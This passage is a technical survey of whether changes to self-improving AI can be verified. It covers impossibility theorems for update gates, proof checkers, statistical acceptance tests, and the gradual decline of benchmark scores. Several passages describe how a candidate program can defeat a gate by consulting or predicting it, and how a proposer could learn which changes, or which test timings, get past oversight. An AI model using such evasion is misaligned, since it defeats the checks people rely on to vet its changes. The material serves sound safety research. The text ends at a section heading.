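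For the proof, suppose that $V$ is both. Let $p$ be a program that always outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. For each program $e$, let $f(e)$ be the program that, on input 0, computes $V(p,e)$ and outputs the opposite, which is 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject". Producing $f(e)$ from $e$ only takes some editing of text. By Kleene's recursion theorem, any such transformation of programs has a program $q$ that behaves exactly like $f(q)$. This lets a program refer to its own code without circularity. On input 0, $q$ therefore obtains the gate's verdict on $q$ itself and does the opposite:

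| Gate's verdict on $q$ | Output of $q$ | Is $q$ an improvement? | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No, $J(q) = 0$ | Soundness |
| Reject | 1 | Yes, $J(q) = 1$ | Completeness |

The gate always stops, so $q$ does too, and one of the two rows must apply. Each row contradicts the assumption about $V$, which proves the theorem.

The proof assumes that the gate always gives a verdict and that the candidate has time to run the gate. It works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, provided programs can attain two different, comparable values. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed $p$ the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, but the theorem also shows how to build a candidate that defeats a given gate. In practice, a proposer may not need the gate's code, because it could query the gate or learn to predict it from past verdicts.

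The designer of a gate can still choose which row applies. Suppose a controller leaves the inlet open at 98 if the gate accepts it, and shuts the inlet if the gate rejects it. A sound gate rejects this controller, and the tank stays safe. The rejected controller would have behaved well, but nothing useful is lost, because the gate can accept a plain controller that does the same job by always shutting the inlet above 95.

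Theorem 2 also rules out a less demanding goal than a verdict on every candidate. No searcher can always return an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. In the proof, the list consists of a candidate $q$ followed by endless copies of the current program $p$. On input 0, $q$ runs the searcher on this list, outputs 0 if the searcher returns $q$, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the searcher returns $q$, it has returned a failure. Otherwise, $q$ is an improvement that the searcher missed, since it returned either nothing or a copy of $p$.

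Randomness does not help either. Proposition 1 rules out a gate that flips coins, always stops, and is wrong about each candidate with probability at most 1/3. If such a gate existed, an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which Theorem 1 excludes.

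Keeping the gate secret makes a bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program with a guaranteed verdict. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop, though the gap in the theorems' coverage doesn't show that people would judge any better.

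### Limits on time and proposals

The impossibility disappears when the gate runs each program for a limited number of steps. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 on input 0 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate considers at most $B$ proposals and allows a fixed time to generate each one. It runs the current program and then each proposal for up to $T$ steps, and returns the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. By Theorem 3, this procedure always finishes and returns only proposals that improve $J_T$. It finds an improvement if at least one of the $B$ proposals is an improvement and all of them are generated in time.

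The candidate that consults the gate now runs out of time. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $B = 50$, the gate uses up to 51,000 steps for testing, including up to 1,000 on the candidate itself. The candidate cannot run this whole procedure within 1,000 steps, so it scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it.

The guarantee applies to $J_T$, not $J$. Under $J_T$, a program that gives the right answer after 1,001 steps counts as a failure, and the gap between the two scores can grow over repeated updates. Moser and colleagues extend the method to agents that interact with an environment, provided that actions and observations are finite in number, probabilities and rewards are known fractions, and each step has a computing limit. The gate can then, in principle, examine every possible history, but with 10 possible observations per step, 20 steps already give $10^{20}$ histories, too many to check in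 practice.

Melo and colleagues would build limits into the AI itself. They agree that no algorithm can determine for every AI whether it has a desired property, but engineers can build infinitely many systems that do have it by starting with a finite set of parts proven to have the property and combining them in ways that preserve it. For example, a neural network without loops does a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. If its input is $L$ bits long, engineers could in principle test all $2^L$ inputs, but this is feasible only for small $L$.

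An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest either a step counter that forces the agent into a final state or a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. The counter is safer because a penalty gives the agent a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Making programs halt is not enough for decidability. A controller could, on input $n$, run another program $M$ for $n$ steps, then open the inlet if $M$ has stopped and shut it otherwise. This controller halts on every input, but whether it ever opens the inlet depends on whether $M$ halts. The inputs need a limit too, as in the network with $L$ bits. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting does not make a system aligned, but only makes it possible to find out whether it is.

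Their more practical proposal is a filter, a judge program that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The device on the tank's valve is such a filter, since it shuts the inlet above 95 whatever the controller commands. A gate that accepts only filtered controllers is sound, and it still allows every safe behaviour because filtering does not change what a safe controller does. The gate rejects safe programs that lack the filter, but each has an equivalent that it accepts.

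When no filter can enforce the requirement, a sound gate excludes some behaviours entirely, not just some ways of programming them. Suppose the requirement is to answer every input eventually, with no deadline, and number the programs that the gate accepts. Consider a program that, on input $n$, runs the $n$th accepted program on $n$ and adds 1 to the result. It always answers, but no accepted program computes the same function, because the $n$th one gives a different result on input $n$. If there were a deadline, a filter could enforce the requirement.

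### What a gate misses when it demands proofs

A gate that requires proofs avoids Theorem 1 because it is incomplete. It always accepts or rejects, and it is sound if its proof checker is, but it rejects some candidates that have the required property because no proof exists for them.

A safe controller that the gate must reject is easy to construct. Suppose the gate accepts proofs in a theory $T$, and a controller shuts the inlet above 95 and also examines one possible proof in $T$ at each step. If it finds a proof of a contradiction, it leaves the inlet open for good. If $T$ is consistent, this never happens and the controller is safe. But proving in $T$ that the controller is safe would also prove in $T$ that $T$ is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The gate must therefore reject this controller, along with infinitely many others that differ only in harmless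 details.

Moser and colleagues prove the general result for their score. A program could go through all possible proofs and list every pair $(p, q)$ that the gate would accept, but no program can list all true improvements. Often $J(p) = 0$ because $p$ runs forever, and a complete list of the programs that run forever would solve the halting problem, since one could run any program until it either halted or appeared on the list. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would make the list complete, which is impossible, so the gate must miss infinitely many.

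With this score, the old program's failure is unprovable, but anyone can confirm that a candidate succeeds by running it until it outputs 1. With a safety requirement, it is hard to prove that the candidate itself is safe, as with the controller that searches for contradictions.

Neither argument shows how many useful improvements a gate would miss. The controller above would be just as good without its search. A working gate would probably reject far fewer candidates because no proof existed than because nobody had found one or because nobody could state the requirement precisely.

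### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm can predict that a safe system will remain safe after it modifies itself. A rule $\Phi$ turns each program $x$ into its successor $\Phi(x)$. The theorem has these assumptions:

- $\Phi$ is computable and always produces a successor.
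- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every $x$ whether $x$ and its modification $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which, by the second assumption, depends only on the behaviour of $x$. The property is non-trivial because the program that never outputs anything has it and the safe program with an unsafe successor lacks it.

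Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system *already known to be safe* will stay safe, and that lasting certification is possible only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, because the theorem also covers programs whose present safety is unknown, and all the difficulty may come from those programs, as it does in the paper's own example. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification deletes all of a program's answers except its answer to input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so if the current version is known to be safe, we can already tell that the next one won't be.

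Under some other rules for how a system changes, its future safety can be undecidable even when its present safety is certain. Suppose the successor treats the current program's output on input 0 as the code of a program $M$. On input $n$, the successor loops forever if $M$ stops within $n$ steps and answers otherwise. A current program that always outputs the code of $M$ is certainly safe, but its successor is safe only if $M$ never stops, which is undecidable in general. A gate avoids this problem by restricting which changes can happen.

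Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a verifier running in finite time can check only finitely many responses, so a system could behave well on those and badly on the rest. This is a good objection to relying on tests, but a proof works from the code rather than from a sample of responses.

The paper's reply to Melo and colleagues has a similar weakness. It uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A single finite machine might therefore be checkable, but no general method can certify every requirement across all finite machines. A particular requirement may still have a proof that covers machines of every size. For instance, a tank of any capacity $N \ge 5$ litres stays at or below $N$ litres if at most 5 litres flow in per step and the controller shuts the inlet whenever the tank holds more than $N - 5$ litres.

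### Supervisors that need supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI to supervise one that no algorithm can certify only moves the problem to the supervisor. To follow everything that a general AI might do, the supervisor must be a general AI too. If it also modifies itself under a rule that meets the assumptions above, its future reliability is undecidable, so it needs a supervisor as well, and adding more supervisors always leaves the last one uncertified.

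This argument has the same gap as the previous one. It also assumes that each supervisor has to work out the other system's behaviour and keeps changing itself. A proof checker does neither. The AI under review supplies the proof, and a program of a few hundred lines can check it without changing, however capable the AI becomes. Gumbau Mezquita does count mandatory proofs as a form of containment, but notes that the AI must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

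People still have to trust the checker. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that any checker, human or machine, could make a mistake and so needs checking in turn, which means confidence can grow but never reach 100%. This is right, but it is equally true of every proof in mathematics, including the proof of Rice's theorem. Yampolskiy says his own paper is "not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". For a small checker that many people have inspected, the remaining doubt is likely to be minor compared with doubts about the specification and the world model.

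Yampolskiy also proposes that capability and control trade off, so that a more capable system is harder to predict and verify. He argues by analogy with pairs such as position and momentum in physics and doesn't prove the claim.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, another version of the paper on containment cited above, concentrates on superintelligence that recursively improves itself because, he argues, a solution for the hardest case would also cover easier ones. An impossibility result for the hardest case doesn't necessarily extend to easier ones. He agrees that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and leaves the cases in between for later work. His central claim is that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers insufficient when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a serious argument against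 building a self-improving superintelligence, but it doesn't show that a proof would fail to reduce the risk.

### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties, which they define strictly:

- A system is *safe* if it never gives a false answer, although it may answer "don't know".
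- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns a system $A$ that always answers and uses no randomness. Let $G$ be a program that runs $A$ on the question of whether $G$ always stops. $G$ loops forever if $A$ answers yes, and stops otherwise. If $A$ is safe, it cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false, so $G$ stops. Anyone who trusts $A$ can therefore prove that $G$ stops, but $A$ can never answer yes.

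Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through graphs. They also relax the definition of safety so that $A$ may give probabilities within 0.25 of the true value. If $A$ always stops, it must still always abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. Retraining $A$ to handle $G$ doesn't help, because the new system has its own version of $G$.

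People succeed here because they are allowed to assume that $A$ is safe. A system that could give conditional answers might also prove that *if* $A$ is safe, $G$ stops, but it could not assert that $G$ stops. People would have the same trouble with a program built around their own answers. The definition of AGI is also very strict, since a system that fails on a single instance does not qualify, even if it is safe, trusted and better than people at every other problem. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern worst cases and that looser definitions may work well in practice.

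A version with a time limit matters more for self-improvement. For any $T$, there is a program that provably will not stop within $T$ steps if $A$ is safe, but for which $A$ must answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost $T$ steps itself. This is consistent with Moser and colleagues' Theorem 3, where the gate takes longer than the candidates it tests. If each successor computes for longer than the last, a gate that runs candidates must also run for longer each time, whereas the running time of a gate that checks proofs depends on the length of the proof.

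### Whether only narrow systems can be certified

Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, which directly addresses the mistake in step 4 of the common argument. Melo and colleagues reach the same view from the undecidability results and present their work as support for Tegmark and Omohundro.

A drawback of this approach is that a gate has to reject any design without a proof, however capable it is. The theorems do not show how much capability would be lost this way, and developers whose best designs are large neural networks may not accept the loss. For such networks, the number of possible inputs and the lack of an exact specification are greater obstacles to verification than undecidability, because each pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps on an input of limited size.

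Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. The paper defines a general system as one that can run any computation and modify itself without restriction. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes, though this would somewhat reduce its ability to improve itself. A system behind a gate is similarly restricted, so it counts as narrow under this definition, whatever else it can do.

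The tank's filter shows how much a "narrow" system could do. Any program can run behind the filter and rewrite itself any number of times, even if its behaviour never settles down. It could learn chess, prove theorems or design a better pump. The only restriction on the program is that it cannot bypass or alter the filter. The level then stays at or below 100 litres, provided the filter shuts the inlet whenever no command arrives in time.

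Gumbau Mezquita also separates narrow from general systems by their mathematics. Narrow systems use theories too weak to describe the whole numbers, while general ones include Peano arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem applies to them. By this standard, much ordinary verified software would not be narrow, because it counts, loops and does arithmetic. Gödel's theorem guarantees that some truths about such programs have no proof in a given theory, but it does not show that the safety of a particular program is one of them.

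The claim that only narrow systems can be certified therefore follows from how the paper defines generality, not from Rice's theorem. It could still be true in practice for the requirements people care about most. Nobody knows how to write a filter for "never helps anyone cause a catastrophe", and if people can use the system for almost anything, such a filter has to judge far more than the state of one valve.

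## How risk adds up over many modifications

When nobody can write an exact filter, a gate has to rely on judgements that are sometimes wrong, and a system that keeps improving itself needs many such judgements. Small risks compound over changes, as errors in a world model compound over time steps. If each change has a 1% chance of being harmful, regardless of earlier changes, the chance of at least one harmful change in 100 is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

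The total risk can stay small forever if the risk per change falls fast enough. If change number $n$ has a risk of $0.01/n^2$, the risks are 1%, 0.25%, 0.11% and so on, and their sum never exceeds $0.01 \times \pi^2/6$, about 1.64%, however many changes follow. The chance of at least one mistake is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so this limit holds even if the mistakes are related. Risks of $0.01/n$ fall too slowly, and their sum grows without limit, although it takes a million changes to reach about 14%.

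The 63% figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but the proofs a gate checks can all rely on the same axiom. If every proof relies on an axiom about the tank's pump, and there is a 1% chance that the axiom is false, the risk from it is 1% after one change and still 1% after a million. Risk adds up only when the system needs new axioms, such as one for each new tool.

### Bounded risk and endless improvement

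Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions for a gate on changes to a system's parameters. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the $n$th proposal if it is unsafe, and $\text{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

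If the sum of the $\delta_n$ is finite, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is finite. If the sum of the $\text{TPR}_n$ is infinite, the gate never stops accepting safe changes. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a gate can meet the first by rejecting every change and the second by accepting every change.

A change can be safe under these conditions without being an improvement. The conditions also overstate the risk when most proposals are harmless. If only one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the chance of accepting an unsafe one at step $n$ is $\delta_n/1{,}000$.

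### Why a classifier runs out of acceptances

A classifier sorts changes into safe and unsafe by measured features. Suppose that it gives each change a score, and that safe changes tend to score higher but the two groups overlap. To let fewer unsafe changes through, its designers must raise the pass mark, which also excludes more of the safe ones. Scrivens expresses this as

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

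where $C$ and $\beta$ depend on how much the groups overlap. The proof uses the likelihood ratio $L(x)$, which measures how much more common the features $x$ are among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If $A$ is the set of features that the gate accepts and $P^-$ is the distribution of unsafe changes, then $\text{TPR}_n = \int_A L\,dP^-$. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, splits this into a factor for the overall size of $L$, which gives $C$, and a factor for the probability of $A$ under $P^-$, which gives $\delta_n^\beta$. Unless $L$ is enormous somewhere, a region that unsafe changes rarely reach is one that safe changes rarely reach either.

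For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the bound $\text{TPR}_n \le C\delta_n^{\beta}$ holds with $C = e$ and $\beta = 2/3$. If the gate keeps $\delta_n$ at $0.01/n^2$, then $\text{TPR}_n$ is at most about $0.126/n^{4/3}$, and the sum over all $n$ is less than 0.46. Even if every proposal were safe, the expected number the gate accepts would be less than one half, however many proposals it receives.

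The theorem covers risks that fall at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. Scrivens acknowledges an exception for slower schedules such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, whose sum is finite but which may let the best classifier satisfy both conditions. So it is not quite true that no classifier can do it, and a second result, about a limited number of steps, is more useful in practice. Over $N$ steps with a total risk budget $B = \sum\delta_n$, the largest possible sum of the $\text{TPR}_n$ is

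$$U^*(N,B) = N\cdot\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For a million steps, Scrivens takes $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$. This allows a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change at each step, which puts the pass mark 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe score and 3.75 above the average safe score. Only about 87 in a million safe changes score that high. Scrivens compares these 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a verifier, a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe.

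A budget of 1 allows a lot of risk. If every proposal were unsafe, it would allow a 63% chance of accepting at least one, the same as 100 steps with a 1% risk each. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling drops from 87 to about 2.

The ceiling depends even more on the separation. At $\Delta = 5$ the pass mark is slightly below the average safe score, so the same formula allows nearly 600,000 acceptances, more than the verifier's figure. A gate could reach this separation by combining 25 independent measurements that each separate the groups by one standard deviation. The theorem therefore applies to gates whose evidence stays limited and does not rule out gates that gather more.

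Scrivens's experiments found very little separation, between 0.06 and 0.09 in three simulated robots. The companion paper *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a 240-parameter network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed the two conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. But these classifiers judged changes by the network's parameters or summaries of them, with no data on how the robot moved. Most also kept a fixed acceptance threshold, so their errors were bound to add up however accurate they were.

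The main theorem also assumes that the distributions of safe and unsafe modifications stay fixed. In a self-improving system they would probably shift, because a proposer that learns what gets accepted may produce unsafe modifications that look safe. Scrivens extends the theorem to shifting distributions if the overlap never becomes too small and the risks fall faster. The ceiling formula still uses one separation for all $N$ steps.

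### Certifying a neighbourhood

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version known to be safe by some margin $m$ and calculates how far the parameters can move before the margin could run out. This requires a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. Any version within a distance $r = m/L$ of the safe one is also safe, and these versions form a ball around it.

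Suppose a neural controller never lets the tank hold more than 96 litres in any permitted scenario, which is 4 litres below the limit of 100. If moving the parameters by one unit can raise the highest level by at most 200 litres, every version less than 0.02 units away from this one keeps the tank below 100 litres. The gate only has to measure that distance, which takes almost no time.

Scrivens's theorem doesn't apply to the ball, even though the ball is also a rule that accepts some changes and rejects others. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, and there are no unsafe changes inside the ball. A classifier that could recognise such a region would escape the theorem too, so the exemption depends on whether somebody has proved that the region is safe.

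The figure of 500,000 acceptances assumes that half of all proposals fall inside the ball, which requires very small proposals. With the 240-parameter network, the verifier accepted about half of random changes at a scale of 0.00033. At a scale of 0.01, which Scrivens used to test the classifiers, it would accept fewer than one in a million, so it would probably accept nothing over a million steps. The comparison with 87 therefore partly reflects how small the verifier's steps are.

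Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, changing only 147,456 parameters that were added to it. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept about 35% of safe changes.

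The guarantee of zero false acceptances for GPT-2 depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant. Scrivens measured how fast perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for safety, but perplexity might change even faster in an untested direction. The estimate would have allowed a radius of about 97, and Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the parameter vector. The 50 successful trials add little assurance, since even with a 5% failure rate, all 50 would succeed about one time in 13. Perplexity also hardly changed within the capped radius, so the trials never came close to the perplexity limit. Staying under that limit would not show that the model is safe, because a model can predict text well and still be dangerous.

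For networks of up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens derived the constants mathematically, so their guarantee doesn't rest on estimates, though it covers only a fixed list of scenarios. The proved balls are much smaller than the estimated ones. For the largest network, the radius is more than 700 times smaller. Scrivens proves that finite constants exist for language models too, but nobody has a practical way to compute useful ones at that scale.

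A system can move further by chaining balls. When it nears the edge of one ball, it runs the full safety check on its current version and draws a new ball around that version. In one experiment, a simulated arm improved over ten balls while its margin roughly doubled. With obstacles added, the margin in a typical run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress stopped, because the best movements passed close to the obstacles. In one of five such runs, the gate wrongly accepted 6 of 400 changes. A correct Lipschitz constant would have prevented these errors.

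Chaining also lets risk add up again if the full check can be wrong. During fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the distance check approved 158 of 200 steps. The other 42 went to a full check of ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and was still unsafe at the end. Scrivens offers these runs as evidence that chaining works, not that the prompts are an adequate test. But with either set of prompts, the safety guarantee for each new ball depends on the full check at its centre being right.

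### Larger changes of design

The distance between two versions is defined only if both have the same set of parameters, so no chain of balls can connect the old version to a successor that has another architecture or was written from scratch. A new tool, like the tank's stronger pump, can also undermine the safety check while the distance stays at zero.

One option is to verify a whole family of designs in advance and let the system choose only within it. Scrivens lists such restrictions among the cases where the limit on classifiers need not apply. Otherwise, each new design needs its own proof or new testing. Redesigns tend to be rarer than small adjustments, so each can be allowed more risk. With a total risk budget of 1%, ten redesigns could each have a 0.1% risk, while a million adjustments could each have only a one in 100 million risk. But little of the evidence about the old design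 applies to the new one, so each redesign needs much more new evidence than a small adjustment does.

### Statistical Gödel machines

Tests can help decide which modifications a system accepts while keeping the total risk limited. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gödel machine's rule that a system may change only after showing that the change is an improvement, but accepts statistical confidence instead of proof. The statistical Gödel machine runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, calculates a lower bound on the average gain, and adopts the new version only if this bound is above zero.

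Each such test has a small probability of approving a change that is no improvement. Wu and colleagues fix a total error budget $\delta$ and give the $k$th test the share

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

The term subtracted in each share cancels the term added in the next, so the shares add up to $\delta$. With a budget of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The probability that the system *ever* adopts a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. A quick screening round on separate data selects the proposals for full testing, and only full tests use up the budget.

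Later tests need stronger evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simple test based on betting. The gate starts with one unit of play money and uses only tasks that exactly one of the two versions solves. On each task, it bets half its money on the new version, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At a fixed level of 5%, the new version passes when the money reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row. With Wu and colleagues' shares, the first test takes 10 straight wins, the tenth 19, the hundredth 31 and the millionth 76.

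A gate therefore avoids the trap that Scrivens describes if it can keep collecting evidence, but not if its evidence is limited. Wu and colleagues prove that when no test can provide more than a fixed amount of evidence, and the tests' error levels have a finite sum, the expected number of acceptances is finite. For 512 yes-or-no observations per test, their limit on acceptances is on the order of $2^{512}$, which is too large to matter, but the tests lose sensitivity much sooner. With at most 512 observations, a new version that wins 55% of comparisons passes their test 29% of the time at a constant 5% level, but under 5% of the time when it is the tenth version tested at shrinking levels.

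It is unclear whether the benefits of a total budget outweigh this drawback. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each in several settings. Between 3.4% and 4.0% of runs adopted a change that was no improvement when each test had a separate 5% limit, compared with about 0.2% under the total budget. Nearly all the extra mistakes were changes that made no difference, and hardly any did harm. In settings where the larger available gains were modest, the total budget cut real improvements per run from 1.3 to 0.3.

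ZayxShawn also prefers a separate limit on each decision, after finding that a variant with an error budget sometimes missed the one real improvement available. Most systems instead keep any revision that raises a noisy score, which is worse than either. When small language models revised their own instructions this way, they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run although no real gain was available, and 72% to 100% of these were false improvements. With the betting test, they adopted almost none. A 5% limit per decision still allows up to 50 expected mistakes in 1,000 worthless proposals. That is tolerable if a mistake only wastes some effort, but not if a single mistake could remove the gate.

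There is little evidence from real training. In a later revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues withdrew several improvements they had originally reported as certified. The revision adds two full tests of changes to a small image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and passed. The second had looked better in development but won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept the old version.

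Other work extends the approach to AI agents that edit the software around a fixed language model:

- Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that guaranteed gains add up. If the error probabilities of all steps sum to 5%, then with 95% probability the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each step.
- Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, requires a certificate for each change against a fixed error budget. On 52 software problems, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta points out that such gates can only select among behaviours the fixed model already produces.
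- Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, reduce the cost by testing a batch of candidates together and reusing earlier scores. In six recorded runs their method read 19% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions.

Cai and colleagues also find a ceiling on how far the system can improve. Their basic rule limits how much a new version's results may change on tasks the old version handled well, and it treats the full allowed change as a possible loss. Suppose the allowance is 5 percentage points, measurement errors add 2, and each task is either solved or not. Once the system solves about 93% of tasks, no remaining gain is large enough to outweigh the possible loss, so the rule can approve nothing more. Measuring each candidate's actual losses raises the ceiling, but smaller gains then need more and more testing.

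All these budgets concern average performance on the tasks tested. Wu and colleagues state that theirs does not limit rare catastrophic losses. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If this is the tenth test and gets only its share of a 5% error budget, they need about 7.7 million. For rare disasters, proof therefore has a clear advantage over testing wherever a proof is possible.

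The tasks must also stay representative. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), a paper on medical software, notes that the usual error budgets work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Cai and colleagues handle a changing distribution by subtracting the total drift from the guaranteed gain, which can leave no guarantee after enough steps.

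### When every accepted change passes the test

A system can also get worse without a single error by the gate. Moser and colleagues, whose impossibility theorems concern a single update, prove this for a series of updates with Proposition 2. The gate scores programs by how many tasks they solve within a time limit, while the true score counts every task that they eventually solve. Take six tasks and four versions:

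| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. The gate's score counts the gain but not the loss, because the broken solution already exceeded the time limit. In general, with $2k$ tasks, $k$ updates raise the measured score from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. The gate measures its score without error, so every $\delta_n$ is zero for that score, and the updates would use none of an error budget. The construction doesn't need a hostile proposer or a program that refers to itself. Systems that select changes by benchmark results, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, could get worse in this way whenever a benchmark leaves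 out something that matters.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit short for routine rounds and occasionally retesting with a longer one. With enough time, $p_0$ scores 6 and $p_3$ scores 3, so the loss is obvious. This works only if the loss shows up in a longer test of the same kind. They leave open how fast a system could drift if its proposer learned when the longer tests take place.

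Medical statisticians know a related problem as bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study rules that approve an update if it is better in one respect and not much worse in any other. Suppose a rule lets each update to a diagnostic program detect one percentage point fewer of the diseased patients if it also raises fewer false alarms. After 20 approved updates, detection could fall from 90% to 70%, even if every update was evaluated correctly. In simulations, gradual decline was common under simple approval rules, and rules with an error budget reduced it without blocking many good updates. Comparing each update with the original version as well as the latest one would reveal this fall, but not the decline in Moser and colleagues' example, where the measured score is higher than the original's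 at every step.

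## What can be proved about neural networks and AI-written code

A practical amount of testing cannot rule out rare disasters, so a gate should require a proof wherever one is available. How much can be proved depends on whether the proof is about a neural network or a program the network writes. A proof about a trained network has to deal with thousands or billions of numbers that no person chose, and such proofs still cover only small networks or narrow claims. But a network can also write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program is correct, and then nobody needs to understand the network. AI has made proofs about programs much easier to produce.

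### Bounding a network's output

The usual way to verify a network is to calculate how low and how high its output can go while its input ranges over a whole region. Suppose a tiny network controls the tank's inlet. Its input $z$ is the number of litres above 95, and it shuts the inlet whenever its output $y$ is positive. In between are two neurons, each of which passes on its input if that is positive and gives zero otherwise:

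$$h_1=\max(0,\,z),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,z-2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+1$$

Engineers want to prove that $y>0$ for every $z$ from 0 to 5, which covers every level from 95 to 100 litres.

The simplest calculation treats each neuron separately. Over this range $h_1$ lies between 0 and 5 and $h_2$ between 0 and 3, so $y$ is at least $0-3+1=-2$. The network is safe, but this bound is too low to prove it, because it combines $h_1=0$, which requires a tank at 95, with $h_2=3$, which requires a tank at 100.

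Splitting the range and repeating the calculation on each part solves the problem:

| Range of $z$ | Lowest $h_1$ | Highest $h_2$ | $y$ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 to 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

A verifier can also avoid splitting by keeping track of how the neurons depend on $z$. Here $h_1$ equals $z$, and $h_2$ never rises above $0.6z$, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the range. Therefore

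$$y \;\ge\; z-0.6z+1 \;=\; 0.4z+1 \;\ge\; 1$$

which proves the claim in one step.

The best verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting the problem into cases. In a deep network the bounds get looser from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split more often. The number of cases can double with every neuron that might be on or off.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

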